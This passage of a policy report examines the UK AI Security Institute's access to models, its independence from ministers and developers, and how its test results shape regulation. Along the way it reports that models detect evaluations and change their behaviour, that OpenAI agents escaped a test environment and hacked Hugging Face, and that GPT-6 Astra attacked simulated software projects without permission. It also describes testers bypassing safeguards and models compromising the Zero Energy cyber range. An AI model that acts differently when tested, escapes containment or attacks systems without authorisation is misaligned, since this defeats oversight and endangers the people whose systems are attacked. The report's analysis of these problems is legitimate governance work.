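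### Air accidents and an investigator that cannot regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules for flying. Congress had good reason to make the NTSB fully independent in 1975. An investigator may find that the regulator contributed to a crash by approving a bad design, and would struggle to write this about its own employer. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it accepted assumptions about how pilots would react. In 2019, after two crashes of the aircraft had killed 346 people, the NTSB reported that these assumptions did not match what the crews had faced.

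The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. According to the FAA, a recipient doesn't have to carry out a recommendation but must formally reply, saying what it will or won't do and why. Replying takes little effort, and it makes a refusal public.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports acceptance rates of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. By 2019, the NTSB counted more than 14,900 recommendations since its foundation, with over 80% acted on favourably. The annual figures hardly change in twenty years, so they may be running totals, which would hide a bad year. Acceptance rates are also a doubtful measure of influence, because an adviser can raise its rate by recommending only what the regulator already planned to do.

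*Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, is less favorable. It examined significant recommendations to the FAA from the early 1990s, some from the NTSB and others from auditors. The FAA generally agreed with them but had implemented only 64% by October 1995. Some of the other 36% would have needed more time, so that share isn't a final failure rate.

A regulator's delay in acting on safety advice can matter as much as a refusal. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended measures to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks, but the FAA did not issue its final rule on the problem until 2008. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by journalists and students, describes other safety improvements that were delayed for years by costs and competing priorities.

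The NTSB has powers beyond giving advice. It can issue subpoenas, so it doesn't depend on an airline's goodwill for evidence. According to the NTSB, it also decides appeals against some of the FAA's enforcement actions. The Arnolt Center reports that limited budgets make the NTSB work closely with the FAA during investigations, and manufacturers routinely supply experts as well. The NTSB's independence consists mainly of control over its own conclusions and the right to publish them.

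The FAA had another conflict of interest because the law required it to promote aviation as well as make it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996, after the ValuJet crash in Florida. Japan tried to end the same kind of conflict in 2012, as Britain had in 2000.

### Confidential reports and candour

American aviation also offers the best evidence on whether people report more to a body that cannot punish them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

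The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish pilots who used it. Pilots had reason to doubt a promise from the organisation that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, and to waive penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. The programme excludes accidents and crimes. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

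Supporters of an evaluator without regulatory power can fairly claim this as a success. But NASA's scheme combined neutrality with anonymity and protection from penalties, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A later programme suggests that the protections contributed much of the benefit. Since the 1990s, airlines have run schemes in which a committee with one member each from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report. Employees still report their mistakes, even though the regulator sits on the committee, because the rules limit what it can do with the reports.

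### What carries over to frontier AI

These cases share a conflict between ensuring safety and promoting an industry. British officials worried about beef exports, the Japanese regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and American law required the FAA to encourage flying. Keeping AISI out of regulation does not address this conflict. Britain and the United States have separated AI testing from regulation more carefully than from promotion. The ministry responsible for AISI also has the job of spreading AI through the public sector, and AISI's American counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce.

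Confidential reporting would be harder to copy for AI. An anonymous pilot is hard to identify among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a report of a new model escaping from a particular kind of test environment could identify the company even without its name. If the news got out, the company could also lose far more than a pilot, who would face temporary embarrassment. A scheme for individual employees would be closer to NASA's, if the law protected them from both their employers and the regulator.

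Nuclear power is a better comparison than aviation or food because, like AI, it has few companies. EDF runs every commercial reactor in France, so French experts have long had to judge a company they can't avoid and whose cooperation they need every week. The French merger is therefore worth watching, though it is too early to base British decisions on it.

AI changes faster than aviation, which weakens the case for copying the NTSB exactly. Airliners fly for decades, so a repair that arrives twelve years late still prevents crashes. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so by the time a regulator has considered advice about that model, the advice may protect nobody unless it also applies to the next one. The delays that the American committee blamed on separate organisations would therefore do more harm in AI. Reorganising also takes time. France was still rearranging its merged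 authority more than a year after it opened, and the leading AI companies released several generations of models in that period.

AI tests are immature, which leaves evaluators more room for judgement than crash investigators have. Crash investigators examine wreckage and recordings from an event that has already happened. AISI mostly has to forecast what a model might do when unknown people use it, which is closer to predicting human cancers from tests on rats. An evaluator's hopes and fears can influence a forecast more easily, whoever makes the decision. Written guidelines can limit this influence, as they did for chemicals, but a guideline for testing AI agents may be out of date before the agencies agree on it.

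AISI could study the distortion directly and cheaply. It could take doubtful runs from a finished evaluation, such as those where the simulation crashed, and have two groups grade them. One group would know only the task and what the model did. The other would also know which company made the model and that its release depended on the result. If the second group counted noticeably more or fewer successes, AISI would have a measure of how much the decision affects the science, and a good reason to keep that information from its graders.

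## Access to models and independence without legal powers

No law entitles AISI to test any model, so it depends on companies for access. It also depends on ministers, who fund it and can change its job. After three years, its record is long enough to judge how both relationships have worked.

### Which models AISI has seen since 2023

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. By the following spring, Politico was reporting that AISI couldn't get access to some of them. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result. The committee also asked the government to name any developer that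 had refused access. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the promised models, and got no reply.

The record of refused access to models is hard to reconstruct. Nobody in a voluntary system has to announce a refusal, so outsiders mostly hear about the ones that somebody leaks.

Sixteen companies signed a further set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would assess their models' risks, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. These promises mainly concern the companies' own conduct, and a company could keep them all without giving AISI access to a model.

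AISI's access to models has improved. Late in 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. Google DeepMind has also let AISI test models. In 2025, the British government signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised closer work with AISI. By September 2026, Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described testing before public release as AISI's normal practice. Developers that publish their models' weights, as many Chinese companies do, also give AISI deep access, though only after release.

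In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window for American agencies to review new models. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the administration had other ways to control access. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

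In September Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. The official said this order of testing was the policy for every new frontier model.

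AISI could presumably still test Opus 5.5 once it was on sale, so it lost only the chance to test the model before release and any special versions that Anthropic might have supplied. But it couldn't test Mythos 5.1 at all, because that model wasn't on general sale.

According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had withdrawn the request. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the American government. The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The wait was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already held back.

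This episode complicates the case for a legal right of access. A foreign government asked the companies to hold back, whereas most arguments for such a right assume that the companies themselves are reluctant. If Washington had issued a binding order, a British law requiring access would have forced the companies to break one country's law, and they would probably have obeyed the United States, where they have their headquarters and most of their staff. But the White House made a request, which a company can refuse more easily if complying would break another country's law.

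A quick recovery also doesn't make AISI's position secure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) judges AI oversight partly by a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person leaves them alone. Pettit was writing about citizens, but the idea fits evaluators well. AISI may see every important model this year, but before it publishes anything awkward, it may still have to consider who could end its access.

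Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should therefore rely less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of private testing firms, develop its free evaluation software, Inspect, into a common standard, and do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. This would make AISI useful even to people who never see its confidential results. This work wouldn't replace early access, though, because testing a model after its release can't prevent that release.

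### How long testers get and how much they can see

No British rule sets a minimum time for testing, so each developer decides how long to allow. The American 30-day window is a useful comparison, but it is also voluntary. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of automated question sets, but researchers studying whether a model helps novices still have to recruit novices and wait for them to finish.

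The version of the model matters as much as the time. Suppose AISI asks a model for help with a pathogen and the model refuses. If AISI is testing the version that customers will use, it learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. It needs a version without the safeguards to find that out. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps AISI judge how hard they are to break, since a determined attacker may eventually learn the same details.

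AISI has had some access to models with fewer safeguards and to unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving government testers both. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies fixed the weaknesses.

Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to the weights and training logs doesn't resolve this. He is right that nobody can simply read a model's intentions from its weights. But testers with the weights can run experiments that are impossible from outside, such as suppressing the internal signals that seem to track whether the model is being tested, to see whether it then behaves worse.

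### The testing law that never came

The Labour government elected in July 2024 planned an AI bill that would have required companies to give AISI their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the bill would also turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The bill would therefore have addressed AISI's weaknesses in both access and independence.

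People expected the bill soon after the election. In early 2025 ministers postponed it until the summer, and Computing attributes the repeated delays to fears of a backlash from the new American administration. No bill appeared that summer. Ministers had given up a legal right of access partly to stay on good terms with the American government, but it still interrupted the voluntary access in September 2026.

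By then MPs were questioning the government again. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

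Narayan told an event at the Labour conference that autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he argued Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can lead to a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from a ban.

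Even if Narayan were right, his argument would apply only to models trained in Britain. AISI mostly tests models trained elsewhere, and British copyright law gives it no right to access them.

### The amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. The bill updates the security rules for services such as energy and health care, and extends them to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' computer systems. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

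Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said the government would explore using the cyber bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It also wanted to find out about near misses.

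The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is intended to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and consultation and secondary legislation will follow. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under an act, usually with much less debate than the act itself.

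Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order developers to run their own tests, and punish those that refuse. A foreign developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Smith thinks this could apply even to a developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to use.

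Both accounts could be right, because ministers often ask for a broad power to serve a narrow purpose. Smith complains that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it. This objection is fair, and the promised consultation only partly answers it, since it would happen after Parliament had granted the power.

If Smith's reading is correct, the amendment would help most after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, for example, the government could require the developer to disclose what it knew and have the model tested, perhaps by AISI, whether or not the developer agreed.

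It is less clear that the amendment would give AISI access to models before release. A new company whose first model has no customers yet wouldn't be supplying any essential service. An established developer might already be a critical supplier because of its older models, but the detailed rules would have to specify whether the government could also demand access to its next one. The approach also fits some dangers better than others, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if no essential service uses it.

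None of this was law at the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to debate it again on 7 December. Even if passed, the bill would fall well short of creating the regulator that MPs have proposed, which would have powers to set thresholds and stop a release.

### Does regulation delay models in Britain?

Smith worries most that new powers would make companies slower to release models in Britain, which has no leading general-purpose developer of its own. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

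The figures come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

They found 68 delays and non-releases. That is close to the sum of 11% and 7% of 375 (about 41 and 26), so they appear to have counted the EU and Britain separately. Regulation seemed to be the main cause in 56 cases. In nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready.

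The study supports a link between regulation and delay, but GovAI reasonably calls its attributions tentative, since the researchers had to infer motives from public information. A company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame European regulation, and one with a real legal problem may not want to mention it.

The comparison between the EU and Britain is better evidence. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, but there were more delays in the EU, where authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. That suggests enforcement and uncertainty matter as well as the text of a law, although the EU also has many more languages to support, which may also have contributed to the delays.

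The law in question was mainly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Britain had no compulsory safety testing during the period. The study therefore can't show how a right to test models would affect releases, and Smith's use of it goes further than the evidence.

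Access also varied a lot by company and model, which the averages don't show. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies. Britain never had to wait for whichever model ranked highest on GovAI's chosen index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was in first place, but software developers there could use the model immediately.

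Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. But they found that American export controls had made Anthropic withdraw two models, and they suggest that American security policy may now be the bigger barrier. Extending the data past August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, would show much more about how compulsory testing delays releases. If delays rose in the EU but not in Britain, Smith's worry would be much better supported.

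### Ministers can rename an institute and change its work

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He focused it more on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ended its work on bias. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his country's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more political task, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

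The American change is more worrying than the British one. Elected ministers are entitled to decide that a public laboratory should study cyber-attacks before other subjects, and AISI's staff could keep testing models much as before. Lutnick, however, asked an evaluation body to take a side in an argument about regulation. If that body later finds that a foreign regulator was right about an American model, it will be contradicting the instructions he gave it.

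American policy then changed again. Jordamøn wrote in *LLMs on Lockdown* (May 2026) that Washington was moving toward mandatory evaluation after 18 months of opposing regulation. The June order was voluntary, but The Straits Times reported that on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. The centre has also changed its name again. Staff planning a multi-year research programme can't be sure what their employer's purpose will be by the time it ends.

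Ministers also have a less visible form of control through AISI's budget. Government funding means AISI doesn't need fees from the companies it tests, but a minister who disliked its findings could cut that funding. AISI has been generously funded, so nobody knows how it would fare under a hostile minister. Congress allotted its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024, much less than AISI's £66 million a year, and this left it less able to do work that nobody had requested.

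### The same people test, advise and promote

Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), her work as adviser covered economic growth as well as national security. Narayan thanked her for building AISI and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres.

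The obvious benefit was that Leung, as one of AISI's leaders, could tell the prime minister directly when it found something alarming. But the government was courting AI companies for investment, and she was helping with both that and the testing of their models. There is no sign that she softened a finding, but the arrangement relied on her judgement to prevent it. She gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons. The government said it would appoint a new adviser, and it could choose somebody from outside AISI.

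People also move between governments and developers. AISI needs to hire from the companies because much of the expertise is there, and Leung came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy the companies.

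Onwurah's letter of September 2026 concerned a more direct conflict. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

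Another question in the letter was whether some conflicts are too big to manage by recusal, where a person stays out of particular decisions. This is a problem in frontier AI because there are so few companies. An official who stays out of everything that affects Anthropic also has to stay out of decisions about its competitors and rules for the whole industry, which may leave little of the job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop research programmes with ARIA, so ARIA's conflicts could also become AISI's, even though ARIA isn't an evaluation body.

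### Who decides what evaluators publish

A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to leave out a trade secret or a working method of attack, but the developer may also decide what counts as one. MPs raised this problem when they complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Developers also publish many of AISI's results in their own launch documents, where they choose what to include.

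A written agreement could deal with most of this before testing starts. The company might have two weeks to ask for cuts, and someone with security clearance who works for neither side would settle disputes. The evaluator would then publish how many passages it had removed and the general reason for each. A company could still refuse, and in a voluntary system no one could force it to sign, but the refusal would at least be informative.

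### Protections that other bodies have

Governments have long protected inconvenient public bodies in well-known ways. A founding law makes a body harder to abolish or redirect, and fixed terms make its leaders harder to dismiss. A duty to publish stops ministers and companies from suppressing its findings. Conflict-of-interest rules limit what staff can own and where they can work next.

| Body | Founding law | Fixed terms for leaders | Duty to publish | Conflict rules |
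|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | None | None | General civil service rules |
| American centre (CAISSI) | None, though a 2026 bill would supply one | None | None for its evaluations | Federal ethics law |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission, with powers under the AI Act | None | None specific to model evaluations | EU staff rules; its scientific panel must be independent of developers |
| European Food Safety Authority | EU regulation of 2002 | Five years for the executive director | Scientific opinions | Annual declarations of interests |
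| US National Transportation Safety Board | Act of Congress | Five years for board members | Accident reports | Federal ethics law |

The three AI bodies have the weakest protections in the table, including the AI Office, which has the strongest powers over companies.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, goes further on publication. It publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of reported harms, and holds its advisory committee meetings in public. Rost rates its accountability for AI devices as "strong", partly because it can also order recalls. He cautions that his ratings are one person's judgement, but the practices are easy to check, and AISI could copy some of them.

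A fixed term protects an official from dismissal only if the courts are willing to enforce it. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, before his term ended.

Protection without a right of access would also create a new problem for AISI. The European Food Safety Authority can risk annoying companies because any company that wants a product approved has to submit its evidence anyway. If a new law made AISI publish every result but let companies withhold their models, some companies would probably stop sharing them. The abandoned AI bill would have avoided this by providing for both independence and access.

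Without waiting for Parliament, ministers could still publish the list that MPs asked for in 2024, showing which models AISI tested before release and which developers refused access, and update it every few months. A company that refused would then at least have to explain itself in public.

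## What evaluation bodies contribute to regulation and how far their findings change decisions

Even with good access to models, an evaluation body without legal powers has an effect only when someone else acts on its work. That could be another tester, a developer, a minister or, if Britain creates one for frontier AI, a regulator. AISI produces work that each of them can use, and in a few cases outsiders can trace how they used it.

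### Test methods that others can reuse

A regulator that doubts a company's safety result needs to be able to repeat the test. In April 2024 AISI publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to run its own evaluations. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that universities, start-ups, large companies and governments all have a part in this work, and that free software can help them coordinate.

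A tester using Inspect specifies the tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them (such as its instructions and tools) and a scoring method. Another team can then run the same test on a different model, or on the same model after an update. If the results differ, the teams can compare their settings instead of arguing about each other's summaries.

AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for confining AI agents during a test, and tools for reading the long records that agents produce. One recent addition, optstop, runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. This could help a regulator, because the number of runs can decide whether a model passes, and people can't easily manipulate a stopping rule that they wrote into the software beforehand.

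Shared software doesn't guarantee comparable results, because two teams may differ in how hard they try to get the best performance out of a model.

### Warning of abilities before they spread

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards and cut off customers who abuse it, but it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. Governments therefore have time to prepare between when a closed model gains a dangerous ability and when an open one matches it.

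AISI measures this gap between open and closed models. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, it found that GLM-5.2, a leading open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In July 2026 it put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on a simulated 32-step network attack. It also reports that a long run of AISI's network tests cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

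OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with very strong cyber abilities, on 4 September 2026. If open models stay as far behind as AISI measured, they will match Astra between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because AISI used easier tasks than the ones Astra can do, and it thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models. Even so, the estimate is useful to a minister deciding how quickly hospitals must replace old computer systems.

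### Checking a developer's own risk rating

Developers rate the danger of their own models. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, which has a top level called "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model reached this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

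When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said the model met the Critical threshold. According to Alex Goryachev, OpenAI released the model anyway, but kept it off by default for business customers until an administrator turned it on.

A company can have reasons to rate itself too low or too high. A low rating may save it the cost of stronger safeguards, and a high one advertises how powerful the model is. An outside check is therefore worth having even when a company gives itself the worst possible rating.

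Two evaluators have provided findings relevant to OpenAI's definition. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This is relevant to the part of the definition about unknown flaws. AISI's test, published on 1 December 2026, is relevant to the part about attacking a well-defended target with only a broad goal.

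### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

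AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones. The earlier networks contained a weakness for models to find, but this one had no deliberately planted way in. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research division and gave it no further guidance.

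| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network. It also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments to test them and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen before in its simulations.

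The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system watched for or responded to intruders. AISI had also turned off one built-in Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

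AISI also misconfigured the router, which gave the models a better starting position than intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The error probably made the task easier, though not easy enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that model faced the same setup. AISI could find out how much the error mattered by correcting the setting and repeating a few runs, for only a few hundred dollars each.

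Chance is not a serious worry here. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate. The interval for GPT-6 Astra starts at about 62% even if its interrupted run is counted as a failure. All three of the regulator's possible rules in the earlier water company example, where the threshold was 20%, would stop a model with either result.

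But these intervals only describe repeated attempts on one network, Zero Energy. Even a thousand more runs on it wouldn't show how the models would do against a bank.

### What the result could and could not decide

The result justified telling organisations to improve their defences, and the NCSC did so on the day AISI published it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. This is the clearest case of an AISI finding changing what another public body did, since the NCSC referred to the result and responded immediately. The NCSC had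 also helped review the network, so it already understood the result.

The test would also support an order to guard the model's weights more closely. AISI tested the models without their safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could remove those safeguards.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. They are good evidence that the models meet the part of the definition about attacks on well-defended targets, though a critic could fairly question whether an unmonitored network counts as well defended. A regulator could at least use the results to reject a lower rating.

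Whether OpenAI should have released the models depends on whether the safeguards are good enough for models this capable. AISI switched the safeguards off for this test, so the rating doesn't show whether they are. A regulator would need a second test, with the safeguards on and skilled people trying to get around them.

It would also need to know how much the models help human attackers, which AISI didn't measure, and how often security staff would catch them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. A median run of 15 hours might give a good security team time to notice an intruder, but many organisations have nobody watching at night.

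Restricting the models might also do little about the attacks Britain is suffering now. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Better access controls at OpenAI could reduce the illegal reselling but would not affect the open models.

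AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other developers' models later. A regulator that restricted OpenAI on this evidence alone might be punishing it for being tested first.

### Fixed flaws and unchanged release dates

The best evidence that findings change products comes from tests of safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of them led to fixes. OpenAI also said that American government testers had found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when the Americans tested it, so the fix came after release.

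The evidence that testers' findings led to changes is strong in these cases because the company says what the testers found and what it changed. But OpenAI had an interest in presenting the cooperation as successful, and it chose which flaws to describe. Fixing particular flaws also doesn't show that the remaining safeguards are strong. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could get around the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

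There is no clear public case in which an AISI finding delayed or stopped a release. Three recent cases show why such an effect would be hard to detect, and why AISI's findings may often have no such effect.

OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to Constantin, the testing took four days and ended on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" at launch, which was consistent with AISI's result. The public record doesn't show whether the test made OpenAI more careful about its safeguards, stopped anyone there from arguing for a lower rating, or changed nothing.

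In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects without permission in almost a third of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had by then been on sale for more than three weeks, so the finding came too late to affect its release unless AISI had shared it privately beforehand. OpenAI may have used the result when it trained GPT-6.2 Astra, but there is no public evidence that it did.

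AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published a preliminary assessment in July. They found that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the model's weights. The evidence against release was not decisive, because the agencies had run only some of their usual tests and found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. On 41 tasks involving a part of the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. A regulator might reasonably have allowed the release on that evidence, but no British regulator had the power to consider it.

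### Help for other public bodies and input to standards

AISI can help public bodies use AI as well as defend against it. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a copy of AISI's research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps government departments respond to cyber threats, published a similar case study it did with AISI.

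That is real technical help, but the centre isn't a regulator. Equally clear examples involving a hospital, energy or financial regulator are hard to find. The Straits Times reports that the Bank of England warned in late November about risks from frontier models, but doesn't connect the warning to AISI's work. Having one evaluator serve many regulators is still mostly a plan.

AISI's work on standards is more advanced. On 22 September Burnham promised the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and openly. Three weeks later AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says that progress has outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

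AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to help the industry agree on good practice that could later become formal technical standards. Those standards could carry legal weight if a law required developers to follow them, or if a court used them to decide whether a developer had been careless. AISI may therefore influence the content of regulation more through standards than through any single test. It should publish its reasons and the objections it receives, as a regulator would, because a standard may be hard to change once companies have built their procedures around it.

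### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter dated 29 November 2026. In it they make several claims of different kinds, which need different amounts of evidence.

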